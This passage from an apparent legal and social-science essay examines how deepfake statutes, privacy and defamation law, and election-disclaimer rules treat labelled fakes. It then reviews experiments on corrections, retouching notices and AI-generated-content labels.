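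The Act contains no clause on labels, but the U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that would let the people depicted sue, has an explicit one. It uses nearly the same definition, then adds that a picture meeting it counts as a forgery even if a label, accompanying information or the setting indicates that it is fake. The bill's findings state that the harms "are not mitigated through labels". Taken literally, this means that d, the share of harm that disappears once viewers know the truth, is zero. That is probably too low, because the findings also mention damage to victims' employment and reputation, some of which presumably comes from people who think the picture is real. The senators cite no study, so their findings are good evidence of what they believed about the injury but weak evidence of how large each part of it is.

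The missing clause matters because the two texts are so similar. Durbin's earlier *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* contained the definition that TAKE IT DOWN now uses, word for word, followed by the clause on labels. Mohlin observes that the later TAKE IT DOWN bill reproduced the definition without the clause, and she infers that the Act likely allows a disclaimer defence. Courts sometimes read meaning into an omission of this kind, and they tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

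One reply is that "indistinguishable" describes the picture itself, regardless of any label. A forged banknote can be indistinguishable from a genuine one even in a drawer marked "forgeries". On this reading, the clause in the DEFIANCE Act only confirms what the definition already means, and leaving it out would not change the law's effect. The clause supports this reading because it applies to pictures that already meet the definition and makes any label on them irrelevant. Its drafters must therefore have thought that a labelled picture could still be indistinguishable from a real one.

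This reply is convincing for a caption under a picture, or for a website that advertises its contents as fake. It is less convincing for a large watermark across the image, because the reasonable person has to view the picture "as a whole", which includes the watermark. A court could therefore convict a man who added a caption and acquit one who added a watermark, although the difference may matter very little to the women depicted.

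Mohlin describes the 2024 bill as covering unrealistic images, but the bill's text does not support this. A composite that nobody could mistake for a photograph falls outside both the bill and the Act. The senators therefore treated realism as important and labels as irrelevant. This is odd if the harm is deception, but it fits de Ruiter's view that hyper-realistic footage interferes with a person's identity in a way a caricature does not.

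| Law | Main test for the picture | Effect of a clear label |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana statute | A reasonable observer would take it for a real record | Takes it outside the offence |
| California statute | A reasonable person would believe it authentic | Probably defeats the charge |
| Florida statute | It shows nudity or sexual conduct that was not the person's own | None, by express rule |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Indistinguishable from an authentic picture | Undecided |
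| DEFIANCE Act (not yet law) | Indistinguishable from an authentic picture | None, by express rule |

No court appears to have decided whether a label defeats a charge under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The first person convicted under it was James Strahler, an Ohio man who, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed his victims through calls, text messages and web posts. Court Watch reports that the charges included publishing forgeries of adults. But Strahler pleaded guilty, on 7 April according to The Washington Times (2026), so the judge didn't have to interpret the Act's definition of a forgery. The question will probably stay open until a defendant who labelled his pictures contests the charge.

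The DEFIANCE Act has not moved since the Senate passed it on 13 January 2026. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) described it as stalled in the House of Representatives on 17 November, when Hilton went to Washington to ask for a vote. She says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), which tracks where members of Congress stand, lists the bill as held at the desk, without a House vote. Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before Congress adjourns. The Senate also passed the 2024 version, which did not become law.

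The delay matters to victims because the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives them no express right to sue. A 2022 federal law gives that right to victims whose real intimate pictures are shared, but NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, considers it unsettled whether that law also covers fakes. Congress created separate offences for real pictures and forgeries, which suggests it saw them as different. But it defined a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the term the 2022 law uses. The DEFIANCE Act would remove the doubt and set damages at $150,000, or $250,000 where the conduct is linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. It would also allow a claim against someone who made a forgery but never shared it, if the person depicted suffered harm or was reasonably likely to.

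### Defamation and privacy

People who cannot use a deepfake statute may have to rely on older law. Defamation law protects reputation only against false statements that somebody could take as fact, so a good disclaimer usually defeats the claim.

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*. The magazine had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom labeled it a parody, not to be taken seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would have believed the story, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that a public figure cannot recover damages for distress caused by such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact and the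 publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, the Supreme Court decided that protecting the mockery of public figures was worth the hurt to Falwell. It did not find that he was unhurt, so the case is poor evidence that obvious fakes are harmless. If anything, the jury's award suggests the opposite. The case does show why an American legislature might allow a disclaimer defence while fully accepting that labelled fakes injure people.

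An English case of 1995, *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers*, comes closer to a deepfake. The makers of a pornographic computer game had put the faces of two soap-opera actors on other people's bodies. A newspaper printed the pictures with an article that criticised the game and explained that the actors had not taken part. The actors accepted that the article and pictures were not defamatory when read together, but argued that many readers would look at the pictures and skip the text. The court refused to consider those readers separately. In the formula for the harm that a label removes, this amounts to setting n, the share of viewers who notice the label, to 1. That assumption is doubtful for a news feed, which people often scroll through without reading closely.

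Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, argues that privacy law is a better fit and should cover "known fakes", meaning sexual images that a reasonable viewer knows to be fake because of a disclaimer or because they are obviously unreal. English privacy law already protects some false information, since judges ask whether information is private, not whether it is true. Keren-Paz compares this to genetics, where if a gene is private, so is every variant of it. Similarly, if a man's penis size is private, he has a complaint against anyone who publishes a figure for it, right or wrong. Keren-Paz argues that a woman's naked body is likewise private, so even an inaccurate picture of it intrudes on her privacy.

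A privacy claim also has practical advantages over a defamation claim. Someone who sues for defamation over a false claim about her sex life has to argue about her sex life in court, when she wanted to keep it private. A gay teenager from a strict religious family who sues for defamation over an outing would have to discuss whether it was true, perhaps in front of his parents. A privacy claim avoids this. In the United Kingdom, it also gives claimants more time to sue and a better chance of an early injunction.

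The privacy argument is harder to sustain when everybody knows that the picture is fake. Viewers of a plausible fake may think they have learned what a woman's body looks like, but a labelled fake is not presented as showing that. For this reason, Benn denies that the wrong is a breach of privacy. Keren-Paz is "not certain" about extending the argument to known fakes, and acknowledges that doing so could punish opinion or fantasy. He answers that an opinion conveyed through a private matter can still breach privacy, just as an opinion based on a defamatory falsehood can still be defamatory. That answer works only for readers who already accept that an invented body is a private fact. Others may prefer his separate argument that known fakes harass and discriminate against women, which does not need the genetic comparison.

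Keren-Paz tests his view on a leaflet that promoted a rock concert in Israel in 2015. It showed Ayelet Shaked, a right-wing member of parliament, half undressed, with an armband resembling a swastika and wording that implied she was a prostitute. Nobody could have taken it for a photograph of a real event. Keren-Paz considers the swastika a fair, if vile, attack on her politics. But the sexual content had nothing to do with anything she had said or done, and it relied on a double standard that damages women more than men. He admits this is a hard case, because the leaflet was political speech and only mildly explicit. He also notes that it does not seem to have damaged Shaked's career, since she became a minister a few months later.

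Judges would have to draw that distinction case by case. Keren-Paz would allow a sexual satire of Donald Trump, given his conduct towards women, and might allow one of a politician who had moralised about other people's sex lives. Satirists would have to guess whether a judge would find the sex relevant to the politics, and cautious ones would leave it out. European human rights law already gives artists considerable freedom. In a 2007 case that Keren-Paz discusses, Austrian courts had ruled for a politician over a picture that put his face on a naked body in a sexual scene. The European Court of Human Rights found that their ruling violated freedom of expression.

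Lawyers for at least one victim seem to share his view of where the injury lies. In New Jersey in 2024, a 14-year-old girl sued a classmate in what may be the first American civil case over a sexual deepfake. Her claims under judge-made law were for disclosure of private facts and intrusion, not defamation.

### Election deepfakes and compulsory disclaimers

Disclaimers suit election deepfakes much better, because a fake speech misleads voters only if they think the candidate gave it. More than 20 US states have laws on such content, and many allow it if it carries a prescribed notice, but courts have been unreceptive to the most ambitious of these laws.

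In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, published a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice calls her the "ultimate diversity hire". California's governor said that such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed AB 2839, which banned materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote. The law allowed parody only if it carried a label in letters at least as large as the largest other text in the video, and Kohls sued on the day the governor signed it.

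In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked nearly all of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The rule on label size was a large part of the problem, because the required label would have filled the screen on Kohls's parody video. The judge also objected that the law punished a great deal of speech, when the usual answer to false political speech is more speech. A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. The judge held that it conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

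The ruling does not forbid every compulsory label. It shows that an American court will consider a label's burden on the speaker as well as its benefit to the viewer, and that the burden is heavy for satire, which often works by letting viewers discover the joke for themselves. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act avoids some of this difficulty by imposing a lighter disclosure duty on satire.

Kohls did worse in Minnesota, where the law bans election deepfakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. In January 2025, a federal judge refused his request to suspend the law. She reasoned that the parody labels on his videos put them outside the ban, so he had nothing to fear from it. This is perhaps the closest a court has come to addressing the question that the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves open. The ruling suggests that a label can keep fake content from counting as realistic even where the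 statute has no disclaimer clause. But Minnesota's test is whether a reasonable person would believe the content, while the federal test is whether a picture is indistinguishable from a real one, so courts applying the federal act could still reach a different result.

### Removal duties and bans

Other measures against sexual deepfakes do not depend on what viewers believe. Besides creating offences, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate picture published without the consent of the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure for these requests, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty.

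To have a picture removed, the person depicted has to identify it, sign the request, give contact details and state in good faith that she did not consent. She does not have to show that anyone would be fooled. The removal rules refer to an "intimate visual depiction" and do not repeat the requirement that a forgery be indistinguishable from a real picture. If the term includes fakes, as the Act's definition of a forgery implies, then a watermark would not prevent removal, even though it might keep the uploader out of prison. A bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced in June 2026 would also make removal depend on permission, which a label cannot supply, and would extend it beyond sexual content. Platforms would have to take down AI-generated deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

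The United Kingdom has gone further by punishing people even if they never share the image. In 2022, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, recommended against criminalising the making of intimate images without consent. Parliament nevertheless made it an offence, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, and a separate offence to ask somebody else to create one. Both offences have been in force since February 2026. The image must appear to be a photograph or film, so drawings are exempt. A person who requests an image commits the offence even if nobody makes it.

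These offences come very close to criminalising what B does in Öhman's thought experiment, where B makes a deepfake of A and never shows it to anyone. Keren-Paz would not let A sue, because he regards a fake made for private use as a form of fantasy, though he sees a good argument for liability if A finds out about it. The British offences apply whether or not A ever finds out. Their supporters could appeal either to the risk of a leak or to Kirkpatrick's view of what the wrong is.

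A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes with the public where this is likely to cause serious harm to the person depicted. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026. It applies to the companies behind the tools, so it can prevent an image from being made, whereas a label or a removal request comes afterwards.

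Minnesota has tried something similar, and the resulting lawsuit shows the legal risk in the United States. A law that the legislature passed almost unanimously in spring 2026 allows the state to seek up to $500,000 each time a company lets a user digitally undress somebody with its software. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, describes this as strict liability, meaning that a company can be liable without knowing what the user was doing. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July to block the law. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) supports the suit while criticizing Musk. Masnick and Moody, in *nudification*, a series of posts on the same site, object that the law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even when the person in the picture has consented.

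A judge ruled against xAI in September, partly because the company had waited almost three months to sue. By early November the case was before the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which may decide what a company has to know before a state can fine it.

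## Experiments on corrected stories and retouched photographs

A disclaimer defence makes most sense if the content does not affect viewers who read and believe the disclaimer. Psychologists were testing a similar assumption decades before generative AI, mostly with written news stories that they corrected a few minutes later. They found that people can accept and remember a correction but still judge the matter partly as if the original story were true. This is called the *continued influence effect*.

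If an accusation still lowers a politician's standing among people who no longer believe it, the dependence share, d, is below 1 even though the harm began with a deception.

### The warehouse fire

In the best-known experiment, by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert in 1994, participants read short messages, one at a time, about a warehouse fire. An early message reported that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some participants later read that the closet had been empty, and others did not. The standard version of the design also has a third group that never reads about the paint and gas.

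Participants then answer questions that test their memory, such as what the closet contained, and questions that require an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The researchers count the answers that rely on the paint and gas. They need the third group, which never read about the closet, because anyone might guess that a burning warehouse contained something flammable. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that participants mention flammable materials an average of four times without a retraction, two and a half times with one, and once in the third group. The false message then added three mentions and the retraction removed one and a half, so half of the message's influence remained.

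In Johnson and Seifert's study, participants who read the retraction remembered that the closet was empty, but still blamed its supposed contents about as often as people who had never read the retraction. In later experiments, a plain retraction usually reduced such answers, but rarely by more than half.

The average effect in the wider literature is smaller. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation. The remaining influence was a correlation of 0.05, where 0 is no influence and 1 is the maximum, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The p-value was 0.045, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the true average could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.1. The difference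 from the warehouse fire is probably because the pooled studies used a variety of corrections, many of them more informative than a message that the closet was empty.

*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a related meta-analysis of how far corrections reduce belief in misinformation, found an average correlation of 0.35, a moderate effect. The correlation was 0.48 for misinformation that researchers had invented but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. People have no stake in an invented story, such as the one about the warehouse, and they haven't heard it from friends for months before it is retracted.

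Researchers still disagree about these averages. Butler and colleagues (2025) argued that corrections of science misinformation are effective, disputing a meta-analysis that had found little reliable benefit. Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the meta-analysis, which had combined several kinds of correction study, in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Researchers disagree less about whether the continued influence effect exists than about how large it is.

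### Why a retracted claim keeps its influence

People who read about an event build a mental model of it, a simplified picture of what happened and why. In the warehouse story, the paint and gas explain the explosions. A retraction removes this explanation without replacing it, though the fire must have had some cause. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a gap in the mental model, which people may fill by returning to the retracted claim. On this account, a detail that explains the whole story should be harder to correct than one mentioned only in passing. Johnson and Seifert tested this prediction in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*.

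The other main explanation concerns memory. The claim and its correction both stay in memory and compete. According to one theory that Ecker and colleagues discuss, a retraction attaches a "false" tag to the memory of the claim. A familiar claim comes to mind easily, but remembering the tag takes more effort, so people can recall the claim without the tag and fail to suppress it. This would explain why the effect is stronger when people are older, when they have heard the claim repeatedly, and when more time passes before the questions. Brain-imaging studies fit this theory less well, since they suggest that people actively recollect the misinformation instead of merely finding it familiar.

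Some researchers think the failure happens earlier, when people first read the correction. Readers may never connect the correction properly with the original claim, so they do not remember it when they remember the claim. Experimenters have reduced the claim's continued influence by helping readers notice that the correction conflicts with it. However, a link between continued influence and poor working memory, which seemed to support this theory, did not replicate. Ecker and colleagues treat the theories as complementary, and there is no obvious reason why only one should be right.

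The theories lead to different expectations about AI labels. Suppose a fake video shows a senator taking a bribe. An AI label explains that someone generated the footage, so it leaves less of a gap than a bare denial would. But a viewer who used the bribe to explain the senator's surprising vote on a bill now has no explanation for the vote. The memory theory suggests that the label will work best while it is on the screen. Weeks later the viewer may remember the scene but not the label, so testing viewers right after the video could make the label look more effective than it is.

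### What makes corrections work better

If the gap theory is right, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause. Johnson and Seifert found that readers relied less on the paint and gas when they learned that arson had caused the fire. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) tested the same idea on a political story in *Displacing misinformation about events*, using a sample of 1,000 people chosen to resemble the US population.

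Participants read news items about Don Swensen, a fictional Alaska state senator who had suddenly resigned. The control group learned only about the resignation. A second group also read innuendo linking it to a bribery investigation. A third group read the innuendo followed by Swensen's denial and a letter from prosecutors stating that he was not under investigation. The last group read all of this and also learned that he had resigned to become president of a university, which he could not announce until his predecessor stepped down. After some word puzzles to clear their short-term memory, participants gave their opinion of Swensen and estimated how likely it was that he had taken bribes or broken the law in other ways.

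| Difference from the control group | Innuendo only | Innuendo and denial | Innuendo, denial and new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of Swensen (six-point scale) | −0.58 | −0.39 | +0.08 |
| Belief that he broke the law (five-point scale) | +0.78 | +0.55 | +0.06 |

The denial repaired only about a third of the damage to Swensen's reputation, even though a letter from prosecutors supported it, while the news about his job repaired essentially all of it. When Nyhan and Reifler weighted the answers to match the US population more closely, the denial repaired only about a fifth, and the job news left his rating 0.20 points below the control group's, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The university presidency may also have impressed participants in its own right, but that would not explain why they became less likely to think he had taken bribes.

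This table does not measure d directly, because many participants did not fully believe the denial. Even those who read about the university job still thought, on average, that it was "somewhat likely" that Swensen had resigned because of an investigation. Some of the damage that survived the denial therefore came from a failure of belief, b. To measure d, researchers need people who believe the correction completely.

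Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's worldview, or come from the source of the misinformation. They work less well if the original source was credible, people had heard the claim several times, or the correction came late. The finding about sources suggests that labels may work better when creators add them themselves, though people who intend to deceive have good reason to leave them off.

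People's worldviews are less of an obstacle to correcting false beliefs than researchers once feared. Some early experiments found a "backfire effect", in which people who read an unwelcome correction became more confident in the false claim. Ecker and colleagues report a developing consensus that even unwelcome corrections usually help somewhat. They recommend detailed refutations over plain retractions, and expect that practitioners will need to repeat them because the benefit can last for weeks but tends to wear off.

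### Correct beliefs and lasting impressions

Someone can have the facts right about a politician and still dislike him because of a false story. Work on innuendo by Daniel Wegner and colleagues in 1981 suggested this. They showed people headlines about named individuals and found that a question about whether someone was involved in wrongdoing could hurt readers' impressions almost as much as a direct accusation. Headlines that denied any involvement also did some damage. Similarly, when Rini and Cohen's candidate has to call a press conference to deny a deepfake, his denial may remind voters of what he is denying.

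Emily Thorson's experiments come closer to measuring d. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information kept shaping people's attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson calls these lasting effects *belief echoes*. Her 2014 dissertation, also titled *Belief Echoes*, reports that they occur even when people fully believe the correction. Disbelief in the correction cannot explain such an echo, so d must be below 1 for this kind of damage to reputation, though not necessarily far below.

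Thorson distinguishes two kinds of echo. An affective echo is largely unconscious. The accusation leaves a strong bad feeling that the correction only partly removes. A cognitive echo involves reasoning. For example, a voter accepts that a candidate did not take this particular bribe, but thinks that someone who is the subject of such stories has probably done something else wrong. Thorson found affective echoes among supporters of both parties, while cognitive echoes were more likely when the false claim fitted what people already thought.

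An AI label would probably affect the two kinds of echo differently. The reasoning behind a cognitive echo is weak if anyone can generate a video of any politician in a few minutes, because the video's existence is then almost no evidence about the politician's character. People who understand this have less reason to suspect him. An affective echo does not depend on such reasoning, so explaining how easy the video was to make may not help. Harris expects videos to create this kind of lasting association, and Thorson's results show that written claims can create it too.

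Ecker and colleagues, however, report that corrected accusations seem to have little lasting influence on people's impressions of someone who is not a disliked politician. They suggest that people may think it unfair to judge someone for something they did not do. If so, an employee shown stealing from the till in a fake video might recover her reputation more fully than a senator would, provided her colleagues believed the label. But Swensen was an invented politician whom nobody had a particular reason to dislike, and he was still worse off after the denial. General distrust of politicians and doubts about the denial may explain some of the difference. None of this research concerns sexual images, where viewers might think it unfair to blame the woman but still see her differently.

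Fact-checking experiments separate beliefs from attitudes in a different way. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports two experiments run during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The larger one had more than 4,000 participants from two survey sources. Some read an article about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime, while others read a version that also cited official statistics showing a long-term fall. In some versions, Trump's campaign chairman then dismissed the statistics.

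The fact-check improved people's knowledge. In one of the two samples, Trump supporters' average answer about whether crime had risen fell from 4.17 to 3.31 on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a larger perceived rise. When the campaign chairman disputed the statistics, the average was 3.62, still below 4.17. Trump supporters rated the article as less fair with the fact-check than without it, but they still updated their beliefs. Their opinion of Trump did not change by a statistically significant amount.

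The second experiment took place on the night of a presidential debate in which Trump spoke of jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio. Supporters of both candidates held more accurate beliefs after reading that unemployment had fallen in both states. Five days later, Trump supporters who had seen the fact-check were less likely than those who hadn't to think he had won the debate, but just as likely to vote for him. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in eight experiments during the 2020 campaign. Fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, and some of the improvement lasted, but their effects on attitudes were "minuscule".

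These results differ from belief echoes. Thorson asked whether a correction restores the reputation of the person a false claim attacked, while Nyhan and colleagues asked whether a correction hurts the politician who made the claim. In their crime experiment, Trump's uncorrected claim had not improved opinions of him, so the fact-check had no gain to reverse. The experiment shows that support for a well-known candidate does not depend much on any one statistic, but it does not show that a false accusation against him would do lasting damage to his reputation.

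Two further experiments in *Belief Echoes* found that politicians suffer consequences for making false claims. These consequences may be greater for politicians whom voters know less about. If voters also punished a campaign for publishing a labelled fake of its opponent, the label would discourage campaigns from making such videos, even if it did little to protect the opponent's reputation.

### From written stories to AI content

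In most of these experiments, people believe the false story for a while before the correction arrives. An AI label usually appears with the content, so viewers may never form the false belief, which should give labels an advantage over later corrections. But in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), even participants who had first read a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect relied to some extent on outdated information. Walter and Murphy found an average correlation of 0.16 for advance warnings, compared with 0.38 for rebuttals.

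A rebuttal usually contains more information than an AI label, because it can explain what really happened, why the claim is wrong and how anyone knows. Ecker and colleagues note that corrections on social media work better when they concern a specific piece of content than when they are general warnings. An AI label falls between the two, because it is attached to a specific video but gives no specific information about the video's claims.

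Laboratory participants also pay unusually close attention. Nyhan and Reifler's participants saw each news item alone on a page, in order, with the correction as prominent as the accusation, so the noticing factor, n, was probably close to 1. According to Ecker and colleagues, most news consumers do not notice or understand labels that distinguish news from opinion or advertising, although more prominent labels can help. The experiments are therefore more useful for estimating b and d than for predicting the effect of a small label in a crowded feed.

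Nearly all the evidence so far concerns written claims, and only experiments with deepfakes can show how video compares. Seeing a politician take an envelope of cash may leave a stronger impression than reading that he did, or people may discount a video more completely once they know it is artificial.

### Labels on retouched bodies

Advertising offers an older test of visual labels. Pictures of very thin or muscular models can make people less satisfied with their own bodies, and retouching often makes the models look thinner or more muscular than they are. Several governments have responded by requiring a notice on retouched pictures, hoping that viewers who know a body is unreal will stop comparing themselves to it.

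Israel passed the first of these laws in 2012. If editing has made a model look thinner, the advertisement must carry a notice that fills at least 7% of its space. The law also bars advertisers from using models who are medically underweight, a rule that does not depend on what viewers know. Since October 2017, France has required the words "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) on commercial pictures in which software has made a model's figure thinner or fuller. Advertisers who leave the words off risk a fine of €37,500. Norway's rule, in force since July 2022, covers changes to a body's shape, size or skin, and applies to influencers who advertise on social media as well as to companies.

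A retouched photograph of a body can do harm without deceiving anyone, unlike fabricated evidence of a bribe. A woman may know that an editor narrowed a model's waist and still compare her own waist with it. Psychologists call this social comparison, and people do it quickly and often without meaning to. If comparison causes most of the harm, a notice that the photograph was retouched should do little to reduce it, however large the notice is.

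The experiments mostly support that prediction. In two experiments published in 2013, the Australian psychologist Marika Tiggemann and colleagues showed women fashion advertisements with no label, a general notice of digital alteration, or a notice that named the altered parts of the body. Neither notice reduced body dissatisfaction overall. In one experiment, the specific notice increased it among women who were especially inclined to compare their appearance with other people's. An earlier experiment from the same research group had found a benefit from labels, but a 2020 meta-analysis by Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers found no reliable reduction in body dissatisfaction.

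Unnoticed labels could explain some of these null results. A participant who never reads the notice cannot respond to it, so researchers cannot tell a low n from a low d unless they check what she saw. This cannot explain why the specific notice made some women less satisfied, since they must have read it. That notice may have backfired by drawing their gaze to the body part it mentioned, as such a notice did in eye-tracking research by Tiggemann's group.

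Small samples are another problem. Suppose seeing the advertisements increases dissatisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, and a label removes all of that harm for anyone who notices it. If everyone noticed it, a trial would need about 175 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If only half of them noticed it, the average benefit would fall to 0.15 standard deviations and the trial would need about 700 per group. Early trials often had a few dozen. A single null result is therefore weak evidence that labels don't work. The pooled result deserves much more weight, although pooling does not help if most participants overlooked the labels.

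Participants may also have learned nothing new from the notices. Many young women already know that advertisers retouch their pictures. If participants knew this beforehand, their dissatisfaction is evidence that the harm can persist without deception, which supports a low d. The evidence is not conclusive, because a woman can know that advertisers often edit pictures without knowing what a particular model looks like. A notice that showed the original photograph would correct a more specific false belief than one that reads "retouched".

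Labelling laws may do some good by discouraging retouching, since an advertiser who finds the notice embarrassing can avoid it by not retouching the model's body. When the French rule took effect, the picture agency Getty Images stopped accepting new commercial photographs of models whose bodies had been retouched to look thinner or larger. Experiments that show everyone the same pictures, with and without a label, cannot detect this effect. It would reduce harm even if d were zero, because fewer retouched pictures would be published.

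AI-made bodies complicate these rules because there may be no original model to retouch. A 2023 French law on influencers therefore introduced a separate notice, "images virtuelles" (virtual images), for faces and figures produced by AI. This notice could work better than one about retouching if people compare themselves mainly with bodies they believe to be real. A viewer may assume that a retouched model is still slimmer than the viewer is, but an AI-made picture shows no real person to compare herself with. If people compare themselves with any body they see, real or not, the new wording will make no difference. Researchers could test this by showing the same picture to three groups, with a notice that it is retouched, a notice that it is AI-made, or no notice, and then checking who had read the notice.

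## Experiments with AI labels on posts, headlines and pictures

A label that appears together with a post usually makes people believe the post less. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of AI labels on pictures. It reports two online experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with a label in a small banner under the picture. Everyone said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task as a distraction, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

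Every label the researchers tried reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A drop of 0.25 would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. This effect is modest, but some participants said they had missed the unobtrusive banner at first, so the effect on people who read it was probably larger.

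| Label | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| "Generated using artificial intelligence" (first experiment) | −0.14 |
| "Altered, manipulated, or fabricated" (first experiment) | −0.27 |
| "Reviewed by independent fact-checkers", under the heading "False" (first experiment) | −0.23 |
| AI-generated and "could mislead people" (second experiment) | −0.34 |

The labels did less to discourage sharing. On average across all the labels, they lowered participants' willingness to share by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. The label that only described a picture as AI-generated lowered it by 0.04 and 0.07, too little to distinguish from chance. Of the labels tested, this one is closest to those that several large platforms use.

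Researchers have studied fact-checkers' warnings for longer than AI labels. In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed research on warnings shown alongside false posts. They concluded that these warnings reduce both belief and sharing, and generally work across party lines. They then pooled 21 of their own experiments, which had 14,133 American participants in total. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarises the results. Participants who saw warnings on most of the false headlines believed the labelled ones 27.6% less than the control group did, and were 24.6% less willing to share them.

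Warnings had less effect on participants who distrusted fact-checkers, but even among those with the least trust, they reduced belief in the headlines by 12.9% and willingness to share them by 16.7%. This may be because a warning prompts sceptics to look again at the headline and notice its faults. If so, a label can help even when viewers do not believe it, and b, the share of viewers who believe a label they have noticed, understates the label's effect.

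### Lower accuracy ratings, unchanged opinions

An AI label can change how accurate people think an article is without changing their opinion of its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested this on 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Their participants came from a panel drawn at random from a list of postal addresses, so the results represent the country better than those of most experiments in this field, which recruit volunteers from online panels.

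Participants read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Half of them saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy fell by 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out a fall of much more than a tenth of a point. General concern about misinformation online did not change either.

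Some of the drop in perceived accuracy seems to have come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. Before reading the article, half of the participants read a short, neutral explanation of the technology and its use in newsrooms. Wang and colleagues expected the explanation to make the label more damaging, but it made it less so. Their figures imply that the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. In mid-2024 many British adults had heard little about generative AI, so the label's effect may well be smaller now.

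The contrast between accuracy and support resembles the results of the fact-checking experiments, where Trump's supporters corrected their beliefs about crime but kept their opinion of him. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found something similar for messages written to persuade in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. However, nothing in the article Wang and colleagues used needed correcting. Learning that ChatGPT wrote it gives readers no obvious reason to change their minds about basic income, so their unchanged support is not a failure of the label.

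### "AI-generated" and "misleading"

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish process-based labels such as "AI-generated", which describe how someone made a picture, from harm-based labels such as "misleading", which describe its likely effect on viewers. Both kinds of label were correct for the pictures in their experiments, but often only one is. A health service might use AI to draw an accurate diagram of how to treat a burn. A prankster might post a genuine photograph of a flood from 2010 and say that it shows yesterday's storm. An AI label would apply only to the diagram, where it may put readers off good advice, even though the photograph is the picture that deceives people.

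Viewers do not fully separate how a picture was made from whether its content is true. Participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments said they learned more about how a picture was made from the AI label than from the "False" label. But they also said the AI label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although it gave no information about that. They may have reasoned that a picture offered as proof of an event is worthless if no camera took it. That reasoning is sound for a supposed news photograph but not for the diagram.

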